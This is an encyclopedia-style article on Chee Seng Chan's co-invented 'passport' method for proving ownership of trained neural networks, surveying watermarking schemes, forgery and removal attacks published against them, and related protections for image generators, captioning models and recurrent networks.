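# Chee Seng Chan: Proving Who Owns a Neural Network, and AI Governance in Malaysia

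## Chan's research and the problem of proving who owns a neural network

Chee Seng Chan is a professor of computer science at Universiti Malaya in Kuala Lumpur, where he leads a group working on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. He co-invented the "passport" method for proving who owns a trained neural network, and from 2020 to 2022 he headed a division at Malaysia's science ministry. According to Universiti Malaya's *Curriculum Vitae*, he took a first degree in electronics engineering at Malaysia's Multimedia University in 2003, then a master's degree (2004) and a doctorate in computer science (2008) at the University of Portsmouth in England. The university's longer *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as head of its Department of Artificial Intelligence from 2017 to 2019, deputy dean for research until November 2020, and dean of the faculty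 for eight months in 2024. When he was a senior lecturer, his homepage, *Chee Seng Chan*, listed his interests as computer vision and fuzzy set theory, the mathematics of categories without sharp boundaries. The topics of his papers up to 2018 include fuzzy differential equations, human movement, crowds, plant identification, computer-generated artwork and the reading of curved text in photographs.

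Chan's first publication on model ownership was *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019), a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Lixin Fan worked at the AI laboratory of WeBank, a Chinese online bank. Kam Woh Ng was a student at Universiti Malaya, and the computer science bibliography dblp also lists WeBank's laboratory and the University of Surrey as his affiliations (*Kam Woh Ng*). Qiang Yang joined the three for the longer journal version of 2022, and Fan, Chan and Yang later edited a book, *Digital Watermarking for Machine Learning Model* (2023). All of Chan's ownership work is joint, and Fan is the first author of both versions of the 2019 paper. Chan's more recent interests include machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data) and testing large models in less-resourced languages, according to *Chee Seng Chan*,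 his page at VinUni, a Vietnamese university where he is an affiliate professor.

### Why a network needs a mark

A neural network is a long calculation governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the network and correcting its errors. This takes data, skilled people and computing time. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that training one very deep image classifier took several weeks on the best graphics processors of the day. The trained network is stored as a file, and anyone who copies the file has the whole product. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, considered the customer who buys a network and then resells it or shares it beyond the terms of the licence. A thief without the file can send a paid service many queries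 and train another network on the answers, a method that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, call model extraction.

Ownership verification is any procedure for showing that a neural network belongs to a given party. An owner who suspects that someone else's network is a stolen copy cannot rely on comparing files, because a thief can fine-tune the network (train it a little further on new data), which changes the weights but leaves the network as useful as before. Researchers therefore borrowed the watermark from photographs and film. In a neural network, a watermark is a hidden mark that the owner adds during training and can check for later.

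Uchida and colleagues put the mark in the weights of one layer. They averaged these weights into a single list and generated a secret matrix of random numbers. To read each bit of the mark, the owner multiplies the entries in one row of the matrix by the corresponding weights and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. An extra penalty during training adjusts the weights until every bit matches the owner's chosen mark. The mark barely affects the network's accuracy, because the network has far more weights than its task needs and many different settings of them work about equally well. With a 256-bit mark, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) had a test error of 7.97%, against 8.04% without one. The mark also remained intact after pruning deleted 65% of the network's parameters.

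The drawback of checking the weights, a white-box check, is that an owner can't do it when a rival offers the network only as an online service. Adi and colleagues got around this with a trigger set, a group of chosen inputs with deliberately odd labels that only the marked network reproduces. They gave each of 100 abstract images a random label, so one pattern of shapes was labelled "automobile". A CIFAR-10 network trained on these images along with its ordinary photographs gave the assigned label every time, while an unmarked network did so for 7% of them. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 93.81% with the mark and 93.42% without. This black-box check needs only the network's answers to queries, and the operator of the suspect service need not know about it.

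Both groups worried mainly about the removal attack, in which a thief erases the mark by altering the network, for example by fine-tuning or pruning it. Fan and colleagues instead studied the ambiguity attack, in which the thief leaves the owner's mark in place and forges a second one that passes the same check.

### Alice, Bob and two valid marks

In their example, Alice trains a network with a watermark in it and releases it. Bob takes a copy and, without changing it, works out a mark of his own that the network already happens to satisfy. When they go before a judge, the detector finds both marks, so the judge has two valid proofs of ownership for the same network. Fan and colleagues drew the case from a 1998 paper on image watermarks by Craver, Memon, Yeo and Yeung, and applied that field's lesson that a mark can be very hard to remove and still fail to establish ownership.

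To make the argument general, they described any ownership scheme as four processes, which they wrote as (E, F, V, I).

The embedding process, E, takes the training data and a trigger set T or a signature *s* (the secret numbers and the bits they should produce), and returns a trained network containing the mark. Training minimises the sum of three penalties: one for errors on the real task, one for wrong answers on the trigger set, and one for wrong bits in the weights. Setting either of the last two to zero gives one of the older families.

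F is the fidelity check, which tests whether the network still does its job about as well as it should. The network passes when |M − Mₜ| ≤ ε, where M is its measured performance on test data, Mₜ is the target and ε is the tolerance.

V is verification, which returns "true" if the claimed trigger set or signature appears in the network with an error rate below a preset threshold.

I is inversion, the process a forger uses to produce a new trigger set T′ or signature *s*′ from the finished network. The forgery succeeds if V accepts the new mark and the network still passes F. A scheme is invertible if at least one process can do this, and an invertible scheme cannot establish whether Alice or Bob owns the network.

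Proposition 1 of the paper states that if the outcome of F does not depend on the mark, an inversion process always exists. The proof shows how to construct one. Bob keeps the weights exactly as they are and adjusts the mark until the detection error is as small as he can make it. The network passes the fidelity check because he has not changed it. This is a far smaller problem than training a network, because a mark contains far fewer numbers than the weights do, and Bob needs none of Alice's training data.

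The proof shows that Bob can try, but leaves open whether his fitting will get the error below the threshold. For marks in the weights, this gap is easy to close, because each bit depends only on whether one sum is positive or negative, and Bob can choose the row of *X* that goes into it. If he uses the list *w* itself as the row, the sum is a sum of squares and so positive. If he reverses every sign, the sum is negative. He can therefore produce any string of bits. Trigger sets have no such shortcut, so that part of the claim needed an experiment. It relies on a familiar weakness of image classifiers, which is that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make them give almost any answer.

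### The forging experiments

Fan and colleagues attacked one method from each family, using networks trained on CIFAR-10.

To attack the method of Uchida and colleagues, Chan and his co-authors froze the network's weights, picked a new string of 256 bits and adjusted a new matrix *X* until the network yielded that string. This took about 50 rounds and 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the original training time. The numbers in the forged matrix were distributed much like those in the real one. The sums differed somewhat between the real and forged marks, but the detector uses only their signs, so the difference does not affect the result.

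To attack the trigger sets of Adi and colleagues, they picked base images at random, laid a noise pattern over each, assigned random labels, and adjusted the noise until the network gave those labels. They scaled the noise to 4% so that a viewer would not see it. The attack took about 100 seconds, or 5% of training time. Neither attack used the training data.

They then fine-tuned the marked networks for two other tasks, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and Caltech-101 (pictures of objects in 101 categories), and looked for all the marks again.

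| Share of the mark detected | Weight mark, real | Weight mark, forged | Trigger set, real | Trigger set, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the original task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning to CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| After fine-tuning to Caltech-101 | 100% | 100% | 43.6% | 46.8% |

The lower rows bear on a suggestion by Adi and colleagues. They had considered a thief who trains a second trigger set into a stolen network, and suggested that the later set might be easier to remove. On these figures, that test would not help Alice, because she would need a clear lead and her trigger set fades at least as fast as Bob's. The forged set leads by about three points, but that gap is too small to support a conclusion, and the paper reports no spread for it.

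A reviewer whose report NeurIPS (2019) published credited the paper with exposing "an important weakness" in existing watermarks. That seems right, though the experiments covered only two methods and small-image classifiers. The original training took only about half an hour, going by the paper's percentages, so the timings are a poor guide to how long a forgery would take on a large commercial network. For watermarks in the weights, however, the algebra behind the result applies to networks of any size. Detecting such a watermark shows that the claimant's secret fits the network, but not that the secret came first.

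### Who was there first

The obvious remedy is to show whose mark came first. If Alice had deposited her mark with a third party before releasing the network, Bob's forged mark would come too late, because he cannot start forging until he has the network.

Adi and colleagues had built this into their design. Their owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the trigger set, which hides its contents and prevents the owner from changing them later. They wrote that the commitment has to be public before anyone runs the check, to stop people from making up a key after seeing the network, and suggested publishing it on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain. The forging experiment attacked the trigger set without this protection. Fan and colleagues briefly considered registration in their closing discussion. They allowed that a central authority might resolve ownership but called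 such arrangements inadequate, without giving an argument or a reference for that judgement.

Liu and colleagues took the opposite view four years later. In their model of a dispute, the judge checks both marks and then compares the timestamps, which they concluded makes watermark forging ineffective. This seems right if Alice registers before others can obtain the network. Otherwise, Bob can register his forgery first and have the earlier timestamp. Liu and colleagues noted that most published schemes do not mention timestamps, that a timestamp requires a trusted third party or a blockchain, and that they knew of no existing model that had one. So in 2019 the ambiguity attack was a real threat to networks as people released them, but a much weaker one to networks whose owners had followed the full procedure of Adi and colleagues.

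Dates do not fully settle ownership, though, because Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can prepare a trigger set before the target network exists. The accuser trains several networks for the same task, alters images until they fool all of them, and timestamps the images, which will then probably fool a stranger's network too. In a test on CIFAR-10 against the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the target network had a different design and different training data from the accuser's, but its answers still matched the false claim on 94.3% of the images. The strictest threshold considered for a judge was 48%. The same method worked on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, with a match of 68.4% against a strictest threshold of 59%. One fairly simple defence they proposed is for the judge to train a few unrelated networks and reject any claim by which all of them would count as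 stolen.

Timestamps and suspicious judges are both safeguards outside the network. Fan, Ng and Chan wanted one inside it, and they based their approach on Proposition 1. The forgery works because the fidelity check doesn't depend on the mark, so they tried to build a network whose accuracy would fall sharply when someone presented the wrong mark.

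## The passport method, its authors' tests and later attacks on it

### The passport layer

The networks in their experiments classify images by passing each picture through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights called filters slide across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces one channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. The network then multiplies every value in the channel by a scale, γ, and adds a shift, β. Training ordinarily sets γ and β along with the weights.

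Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in the extended version of *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, took that freedom away in a few chosen layers, which they called passport layers. There the network computes the scale and shift from the filter weights W and two secret arrays of numbers, Pᵧ and Pᵦ, which together make up the passport:

γ = Avg(W ∗ Pᵧ) and β = Avg(W ∗ Pᵦ)

The asterisk stands for the same sliding multiplication that the layer applies to pictures, and Avg averages the result to one number per channel. Training therefore adjusts the filter weights until they both find patterns in pictures and turn the passport into suitable scales and shifts.

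If a channel's filter has only two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and the passport is 0.4 and 0.1, the scale is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × 0.1 = 0.18. A forger who presents −0.4 and 0.1 gets −0.22. If the filter's response to some part of a picture is 2 and the shift is zero, the true passport gives 0.36 and the forged one −0.44. The next step in these networks replaces negative values with zero, so the forged passport removes a pattern that later layers need. One of the test networks had 896 channels in its passport layers, so a wrong passport can cause errors in many places.

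A passport can consist of random numbers, but Fan and colleagues preferred to make theirs from pictures. They fed 20 pictures through a trained network of the same design, saved the values at each layer, and picked one picture's values at random for each passport layer. Three passport layers allow only 20³, or 8,000, combinations, so the protection has to come from keeping the pictures secret. The pictures used in the experiments came from the test data, according to their code page. An owner protecting a real network would want private pictures, and Fan and colleagues suggest identity photographs or a company logo.

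### Spelling a name in plus and minus signs

A passport that makes the network work well does not yet name anyone. The authors therefore added a signature, a text encoded in the plus and minus signs of the scales. During training, a penalty called the sign loss pushes each scale to the side of zero that the owner has chosen:

R = Σ max(γ₀ − γᵢbᵢ, 0)

Here γᵢ is the scale of channel i, bᵢ is the sign the owner wants (+1 or −1), and γ₀ is a small margin, normally 0.1. If the scale is 0.18 and the owner wants a plus, the term is max(0.1 − 0.18, 0), which is zero. If the owner wants a minus, the term is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, and training pushes the scale down until it reaches −0.1.

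The signs of eight scales encode one character. In one trained network the first eight scales were −0.1113, 0.2344, 0.2494, 0.4885, −0.1021, 0.3889, −0.1225 and −0.3401. Reading each plus as 1 and each minus as 0 gives 01110100, which is binary for 116, the code for "t" in ASCII, the standard numbering of characters. A layer with 256 channels has room for 32 characters, enough for the authors' text, "this is an example signature". The network with this text scored 90.89% on CIFAR-10, against 91.12% for an unmarked one. Accuracy fell to 82.83% when the scales spelled the text with several wrong letters, and to 11.44% when the text was completely wrong.

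Fan and colleagues also suggested why these signs should survive later training. To change sign, a scale has to pass through zero, but a scale near zero almost switches its channel off, and the signal that would push it further fades too. They had no proof of this, but reported that they had seen no counterexample.

### Three ways to use a passport

The authors proposed three schemes, V1, V2 and V3, which differ mainly in who holds the passport. They ran their tests on AlexNet, an older design with five convolutional layers, and ResNet-18, a deeper one.

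| | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users receive | Network and passport | Network only | Network only |
| Extra training time, AlexNet | 27% | 125% | 153% |
| Extra training time, ResNet-18 | 18% | 116% | 127% |
| Extra running time | About 10% | None | None |
| How the owner checks a suspect network | Passport | Passport | Trigger set, then passport |

V1 is the simplest, but every customer has to run the network with the passport and protect it, which makes the passport hard to keep secret.

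V2 avoids this by training the network in two modes at once, with ordinary scales and with passport scales. Users get only the ordinary scales. In a dispute, the owner puts the passport layers back, reads the signature and checks that the network still performs well. Alternating between the two modes more than doubles the training time. It also interferes with batch normalisation, a common technique that keeps the values in a network within a steady range by using running averages from training, so the authors switched to group normalisation, which does not use these averages.

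V2 can verify ownership only with white-box access to the model. V3 adds a trigger set so that the owner can first gather evidence through queries and then ask for the weights.

### What the authors measured

Fan and colleagues put passports in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet-18. They generally repeated each experiment five times and tried 50 fake passports. The marked networks were about as accurate as unmarked networks with the same kind of normalisation.

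| Accuracy | Unmarked, batch norm. | V1 | Unmarked, group norm. | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.12% | 90.91% | 90.88% | 89.44% | 89.15% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.85% | 94.62% | 93.65% | 93.41% | 93.26% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.26% | 68.31% | 65.09% | 64.09% | 63.67% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.25% | 75.52% | 72.06% | 72.15% | 72.10% |

This comparison slightly understates the accuracy lost with V2 and V3, because changing the normalisation also lowers accuracy. With V2, ResNet-18 reaches 72.15% on CIFAR-100, about four points below the best unmarked network.

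The signature survived fine-tuning for a different task, with a detection rate of at least 99.9% in every case. The trigger sets in V3 were detected much less reliably after fine-tuning, at rates between 4.67% and 78.67%. Pruning 60% of the parameters left the signature nearly intact, while the network's accuracy fell by 5% to 25%. The marked networks were also somewhat less useful as a starting point for new tasks. ResNet-18 moved from CIFAR-10 to Caltech-101 reached 72.13% accuracy under V1, against 78.98% for the unmarked network.

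Random forgeries gave about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, no better than guessing. The authors then assumed a forger who had all the training data, kept the weights fixed and adjusted the scales and shifts to get the best accuracy he could. On CIFAR-10 he reached at most 84% with AlexNet and 70% with ResNet-18. For CIFAR-100 the paper gives 44% and 35% in one passage and 40% and 38% in another.

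The journal version, *DeepIPR* (Fan, Ng and colleagues, 2022), also states in its abstract that passports withstand both removal and forgery. In September 2022 Fan and colleagues updated their published code with an experiment on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and a script for an attack that flips the signs. The code page lists the ImageNet experiment but doesn't give its results.

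### Reruns by other groups

Two groups that built rival passport designs also retested the original and got different results. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with group normalisation. The passport network, as users would run it, reached 72.55% accuracy, slightly above the 72.02% of their unmarked network. In the same setting, Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, measured 68.19% for the passport network and 72.16% for the unmarked one. With batch normalisation on AlexNet, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.79% to 32.70%, but Fan and colleagues had advised against this combination.

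The results on fine-tuning also disagree. Liu, Weng and colleagues recovered the whole signature after moving ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues, using the authors' published code, recovered 88.87% of it with group normalisation and 81.45% with batch normalisation. Their average over eight such tests of ResNet-18 was 83.51%, below the 95% they required for an ownership claim, although AlexNet averaged 98.93%. The signature clearly survives much better than a trigger set, but the near-perfect figures in the original paper may depend on details of the training.

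### What Proposition 2 assumes

The authors base their argument that passports resist forgery on Proposition 2, the counterpart of their proof that forgers can always attack older watermarks. Under this proposition, a scheme is non-invertible if the result of the fidelity check depends on the mark and a forged passport lowers the network's performance by more than the tolerance ε.

The one-sentence proof is that a network whose performance has dropped by more than ε fails the fidelity check, so the forgery fails too. This is correct, but it assumes that a forged passport causes such a drop, which is what an owner needs to know. The algebra of the passport layer does not rule out a second passport that works as well as the real one, so the method's security rests on experiments. A failed forgery in an experiment shows only that one way of forging a passport failed.

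The choice of ε makes this worse. Fan and colleagues set it at 3% for AlexNet and 20% for ResNet-18 after seeing how well their forgeries performed. The best forgery on AlexNet was about seven points below the real passport, so it failed at 3% but would have passed at 20%. A judge would need a limit fixed in advance, for reasons unrelated to the forgery in dispute.

The NeurIPS reviewers saw both problems in 2019. One reviewer of Fan and colleagues' paper called the late choice of tolerance "very ad hoc". Another wrote that a forger who knew the method and had the data could easily learn a working passport while keeping the weights fixed. The meta-reviewer reported a long discussion of ambiguity attacks and recommended accepting the paper because the authors' reply had dealt with most of the concerns.

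The extended version includes a harder test, similar to one a reviewer had proposed, in which an insider already has the real passport and signature. When the insider changed 10% of the signs, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about five points, and changing half of them lowered it by about 50. But when he left the signs alone, he could make a different passport with almost no loss of accuracy. The authors argued that this was harmless because the signs would still spell the owner's text. That is a fair answer if the text is "Copyright to Alice", since the insider gains little from a passport that names her, but it is weaker if the signature is an arbitrary string of bits.

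### Forged passports that work

In *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023), Chen, Tian and colleagues, at two universities in Macau and a research institute in Shenzhen, published the attack that the reviewer had expected. They first tested whether other working passports exist. They took a ResNet-18 with one passport layer, started its 64 scales from various combinations of signs, and retrained with the full training data. Accuracy returned to nearly the original 94.70%, although only about 60% of the signs matched the real ones, so more than one set of scales could work.

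They then looked for such substitutes using much less data. Their forger has the network's weights but not the passport, and adds a small auxiliary network that generates the scales and helps them change sign more easily.

| Network and task | Share of training data used | Real passport | Forged passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 88.88% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 94.81% | 92.11% |
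| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10% | 75.05% | 73.26% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 10% | 55.43% | 47.85% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 90.20% | 84.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2% | 75.05% | 70.12% |

Every ResNet-18 forgery in the table easily passes by the tolerances that Fan and colleagues chose. The AlexNet forgery passes with 10% of the data and fails with 2%. The forged signatures were also quite different from the real ones. In the first two rows, 80.3% and 46.8% of the signs differed, compared with about half for two unrelated signatures. The forger does not need the owner's training images. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 similar images that the owner had not trained on and got a ResNet-18 to 92.17% accuracy, compared with 93.12% with the real passport.

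Even without the auxiliary network, adjusting the scales directly with 10% of the data gave 70.73% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Fan and colleagues had reported no more than 38% for a forger with all the data. The set-ups were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the passport looked strong in the original test largely because the forging method was weak.

The passport method still has two advantages. Forging the older watermarks needed no training data, whereas this attack needs thousands of images to work well, and a thief with only a thousand loses five or six points of accuracy. The forged signs are also whatever the search produces. If Alice's signature spells her name and Bob's is a jumble, a sensible judge might well believe Alice, although the formal scheme has no rule that says so. Chen and colleagues did not try to forge a passport with a readable text of their choosing.

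They suggested two possible remedies: placing the passport layers at secret locations, or putting the mark in the values that flow through the network instead of in its weights. The latest update Fan and colleagues list on their code page is from September 2022, before this attack appeared.

### Tying the signature to the passport

Liu, Weng and colleagues studied the insider's forgery in more detail. They pointed out that a former employee might have the real passport, and that everybody has it after one public verification. They started from the real passport of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and made a forged one that reproduced every bit of the signature and gave 94.92% accuracy, against 94.86% for the original. The two passports had a cosine similarity of −0.44, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

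Their remedy, Trapdoor Normalization, uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of bits. A small change to the file changes the string completely, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to a file. The owner hashes the passport and uses the result as the signature. The judge hashes a claimant's passport and compares the result with the signs in the network. A forger who alters the passport therefore also changes the signature it has to match. Liu, Weng and colleagues put the chance of matching 90% of a 320-bit signature by luck at no more than 4 × 10⁻⁵¹.

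This is a much better argument than Proposition 2 because it relies on a well-studied property of hash functions rather than on the failure of particular forgeries. The owner has to choose the passport before training, so the hash does roughly the same job inside the network as the published commitment of Adi and colleagues did outside it. However, the signature can no longer spell a name, and the hash can't stop a thief from presenting a stolen copy of the real passport as his own.

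Xu and colleagues tested the remedy on a wider range of designs in May 2025. They gave a forger the real passport and 30% of the training data, then tested the forgeries on four earlier methods: DeepIPR, a 2020 refinement called passport-aware normalisation, Trapdoor Normalization, and Steganographic Passport, which hides users' identities in the passport pictures. The forgeries worked normally in all four. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, they gave accuracies between 89.38% and 90.91%, compared with 91.09% for an unprotected network, and reproduced the whole signature. Only a hash check distinguished them from the real passport, and DeepIPR and passport-aware normalisation don't have one. In the other two methods, about half of the bits matched, as they would by chance.

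Their own design, CHIP, keeps the hash check and restores the readable name. It uses a chameleon hash, which behaves like an ordinary hash except that the holder of a secret key can find other inputs with the same result. The owner can therefore issue each customer a different passport that leads to the same signature, and trace a leaked copy to the customer whose passport runs it. A separate certificate, which also goes into the hash, contains the owner's copyright text. CHIP also feeds the passport more directly into the scales, so a forged passport reduces accuracy more. The same attack lowered it by 13.68 points on average. Protection makes training take about 3.7 times as long for AlexNet and 3.4 times as long for ResNet-18, a serious drawback for a network that already takes weeks to train.

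## Ownership protection for image generators, captioning models and recurrent networks

The passport method protects networks that sort pictures into classes, and parts of it don't fit other kinds of network. A trigger set pairs pictures with wrong class labels, but an image generator produces no labels, and its input may be only a list of random numbers. A recurrent network reads or writes text one word at a time, using the same weights at every step and carrying a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. A disturbance can therefore affect every later word, whereas an image classifier passes each picture through its passport layers only once. Chan's group developed three methods for these cases between 2020 and 2022.

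### A logo inside an image generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021) first showed that forged marks are a problem for GANs too. They put Uchida and colleagues' weight mark into two generators, forged a second mark for each, and read both marks with no wrong bits.

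Their own method gives the generator a logo that anyone can see. One of their generators, DCGAN, turns 128 random numbers into a small picture. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, so values far from zero almost never occur. To make a trigger, the owner sets five of them to −10. Training then teaches the generator to respond with its usual picture plus the owner's logo, using an added penalty:

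L = 1 − SSIM(G(x), y)

G(x) is the picture the generator makes from trigger x, and y is the target picture with the logo. SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two pictures look, and equals 1 when they are identical. The trigger has to be unlike ordinary input. When Ong and colleagues set the five numbers to zero instead, the generator produced almost black pictures.

The other two generators take pictures as input, so the trigger is a picture with a patch of random noise on it. SRGAN enlarges photographs fourfold, and CycleGAN turns colour-coded maps of street scenes into photographs.

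The generators also carry a sign signature, but they have no passport, so anyone who copies a generator's file can run it at full quality. The sign loss acts directly on the ordinary scales, and DCGAN's 448 scales can hold 56 characters.

The marks had little effect on image quality. On CIFAR-10, DCGAN had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones) of 26.27 with both marks and 26.54 without them. The logo was less secure. Ong and colleagues considered it unmistakable when its structural similarity (SSIM) score was above 0.75.

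| Generator | Logo before attack (SSIM) | After fine-tuning | After overwriting | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 26% |
| SRGAN | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 23% |
| CycleGAN | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 17% |

In the overwriting attack, the thief uses the same method to train his own logo into the generator. Ong and colleagues replied that this also makes the generator worse and that the signature survives without an error. The damage is clear for DCGAN, whose FID rose to 35.68. For CycleGAN, the share of pixels that matched the street map fell only from 0.58 to 0.57. A thief can therefore destroy the only mark that the owner can check through queries, with almost no loss of quality. The owner needs the weights to read the surviving signature, but she has lost the evidence that would justify demanding them.

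The paper's tests of ambiguity attacks are also fairly weak. Flipping 10% of the signs at random raised DCGAN's FID from 26 to 91, but the paper reports no attempt to repair the damage by retraining, as Chen and colleagues later did with classifiers. It also reports no search for a new trigger on an unaltered generator, which would be the closest equivalent of the 2019 forgeries.

### A key in the caption writer's memory

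A captioning model describes a photograph in a sentence. In *Protect, Show, Attend and Tell*, Lim, Chan and colleagues (2020) first tried the passport method on one, with poor results. They scored the captions with CIDEr-D, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

| CIDEr-D score | MS-COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.30 | 41.80 |
| Passport, real | 84.45 | 28.22 |
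| Passport, forged | 83.00 | 26.50 |
| New method, real key (multiplied) | 91.60 | 40.17 |

The passport cost the honest owner about ten points or more, and a forger lost less than two points beyond that.

Their replacement puts a key in the hidden state. The model uses an image network to extract features from the photograph, then an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to write the caption. The LSTM's hidden state has 512 numbers. The owner turns a chosen text into a key of 512 values, each +1 or −1, and the network combines the key with the hidden state before every word. One version adds the two, and the other multiplies them entry by entry, so each −1 flips a number's sign. In the multiplying version, a forger whose key is 75% correct would give 128 numbers the wrong sign at every word. Such a key cut the score on MS-COCO by almost half, and some captions broke down into "a man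 and a man and a man".

This stops a thief only if he lacks the key. Lim and colleagues let the owner either give customers the key or build it into the model. If the key is built in, a thief who copies the model file also gets the key.

They also moved the sign signature from the weights to the hidden state, because a thief can scramble text stored in the weights by rearranging a layer's channels, which doesn't change the model's output. The same objection applies to the signature in the GAN paper, which is stored in the scales.

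The signature held up fairly well under pruning. With 60% of the parameters removed, at least 84% of it was still detectable on Flickr30k and 91% on MS-COCO. It did much worse when a model trained on one collection was fine-tuned on the other. The detection rate then fell to about 70% to 73%, where chance would give about 50%. An attacker who knew the method, the training data and the key could also retrain the model with a new key and signature. On MS-COCO, this lowered the multiplying version's score only from 91.6 to 89.6 and left 68% of the owner's signature.

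Lim and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and wrote that it hinders releasing a model openly, since the owner must hide the key, the training procedure and its exact settings, even though the method's code is public.

The key also worked less well in two stronger captioning designs. On MS-COCO, the Up-Down model scored 111.13 without protection, 101.93 with the real key and 84.33 with a forged one. SCST scored 111.33, 101.87 and 90.53 under the same three conditions. The formulas for both designs contain a switch that applies a real key to the hidden state and a forged key to the picture's features. A thief running a copy of the model could set the switch, so the scores for forged keys may overstate the protection.

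The method added 21 minutes to the 20 hours and 10 minutes of training on MS-COCO and did not slow captioning. Lim and colleagues also proposed a black-box check in which a red patch on a photograph makes the model return a fixed sentence, but they reported no results for it.

### A gate for recurrent networks

Tan, Wong and Chan (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, extended the idea to recurrent networks in general. Their key is a sequence, such as a set of sentences, which the network processes alongside the real input. At each step *t*, it computes a gate from the key:

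gₜ = σ(W kₜ + U h′ₜ₋₁ + b)

Here kₜ is the current item of the key, h′ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state that the key has produced so far, and W, U and b are the network's existing weights. The function σ maps every result to a value between 0 and 1. The network then multiplies its working hidden state by the gate. With the real key, most gate values are close to 1, so information passes through. Information is lost at every step with a wrong key because the gate values are lower. In the translation examples, sentences start reasonably well and then deteriorate.

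Tan and colleagues tested this "Gatekeeper" on sorting questions into six types, translating English into French, and recognising handwritten digits read one pixel at a time. They used two types of recurrent network, LSTMs and the simpler GRUs. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. All the protected networks below also have a trigger set.

| Network and task | Unprotected | Protected, no key | Real key | Wrong key | Training time |
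|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, questions | 87.88% | 86.16% | 86.21% | 75.78% | 4.2 times |
| GRU, questions | 88.48% | 86.05% | 86.79% | 83.76% | 4.0 times |
| GRU, translation | 29.33 | 29.11 | 29.15 | 13.62 | 2.3 times |
| LSTM, digits | 98.38% | 98.17% | 98.18% | 18.37% | 4.0 times |
| GRU, digits | 98.36% | 97.97% | 97.95% | 21.15% | 3.9 times |

A wrong key lowers performance by between about 3 and about 80 points. The GRU loses only about 3 points on the question task, so a judge would struggle to tell a real key from a forged one there by performance alone.

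The "no key" column matters more to a thief. These networks use what Tan and colleagues call the public scheme, in which training alternates between running with the gate and without it, so neither users nor thieves need the key. The wrong-key penalty matters only in a dispute, when someone presents a key as proof. In the private scheme, users have to supply the key, but all the main experiments used the public one.

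The public scheme does support a black-box check, which uses altered training examples as triggers. For the question task, the owner shuffles the labels of some training questions, so that "When was Ozzy Osbourne born?" is labelled as asking for a description instead of a number. For translation, she pairs sentences with unrelated French ones. The protected networks reproduced every trigger answer in the text tasks when running without the key. After fine-tuning, with the real key in place, they still reproduced at least 98.77% of those answers.

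Forgery is harder to rule out. Tan and colleagues trained a new key into each finished network and found that the old key still worked, with accuracy down by less than one point, so both keys pass the check. They proposed settling the dispute with a sign signature in the first hidden state that the key produces. This signature remained fully readable after the attack, and changing 40% of its signs cut the LSTM's accuracy on questions from 86.21% to 60.93%. However, a new key produces its own hidden state, which might carry text chosen by the thief. Tan and colleagues reported no test of this and left full protection against overwriting to future work.

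### Attacks from outside the group

Other researchers have broken the signatures in the first two methods. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) attacked nine published schemes, including DeepIPR and those for GANs and captioning models. They added "dummy neurons", extra units whose effects cancel out, and shuffled them among the real ones. The network's outputs stay the same, but a detector that expects the signs in a fixed order can no longer read the signature. The attack needs no training data and no knowledge of the watermark. It made the signatures of a DCGAN and a captioning model unreadable without any loss of performance, so moving the signature to the hidden state did not prevent the attack.

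Yan and colleagues did not test the GAN's visible logo or the Gatekeeper. The logo should survive the addition of dummy neurons, because they don't change the output for any input. But overwriting removes the logo and leaves the signature, which dummy neurons remove, so a thief who used both attacks might leave the owner with neither mark.

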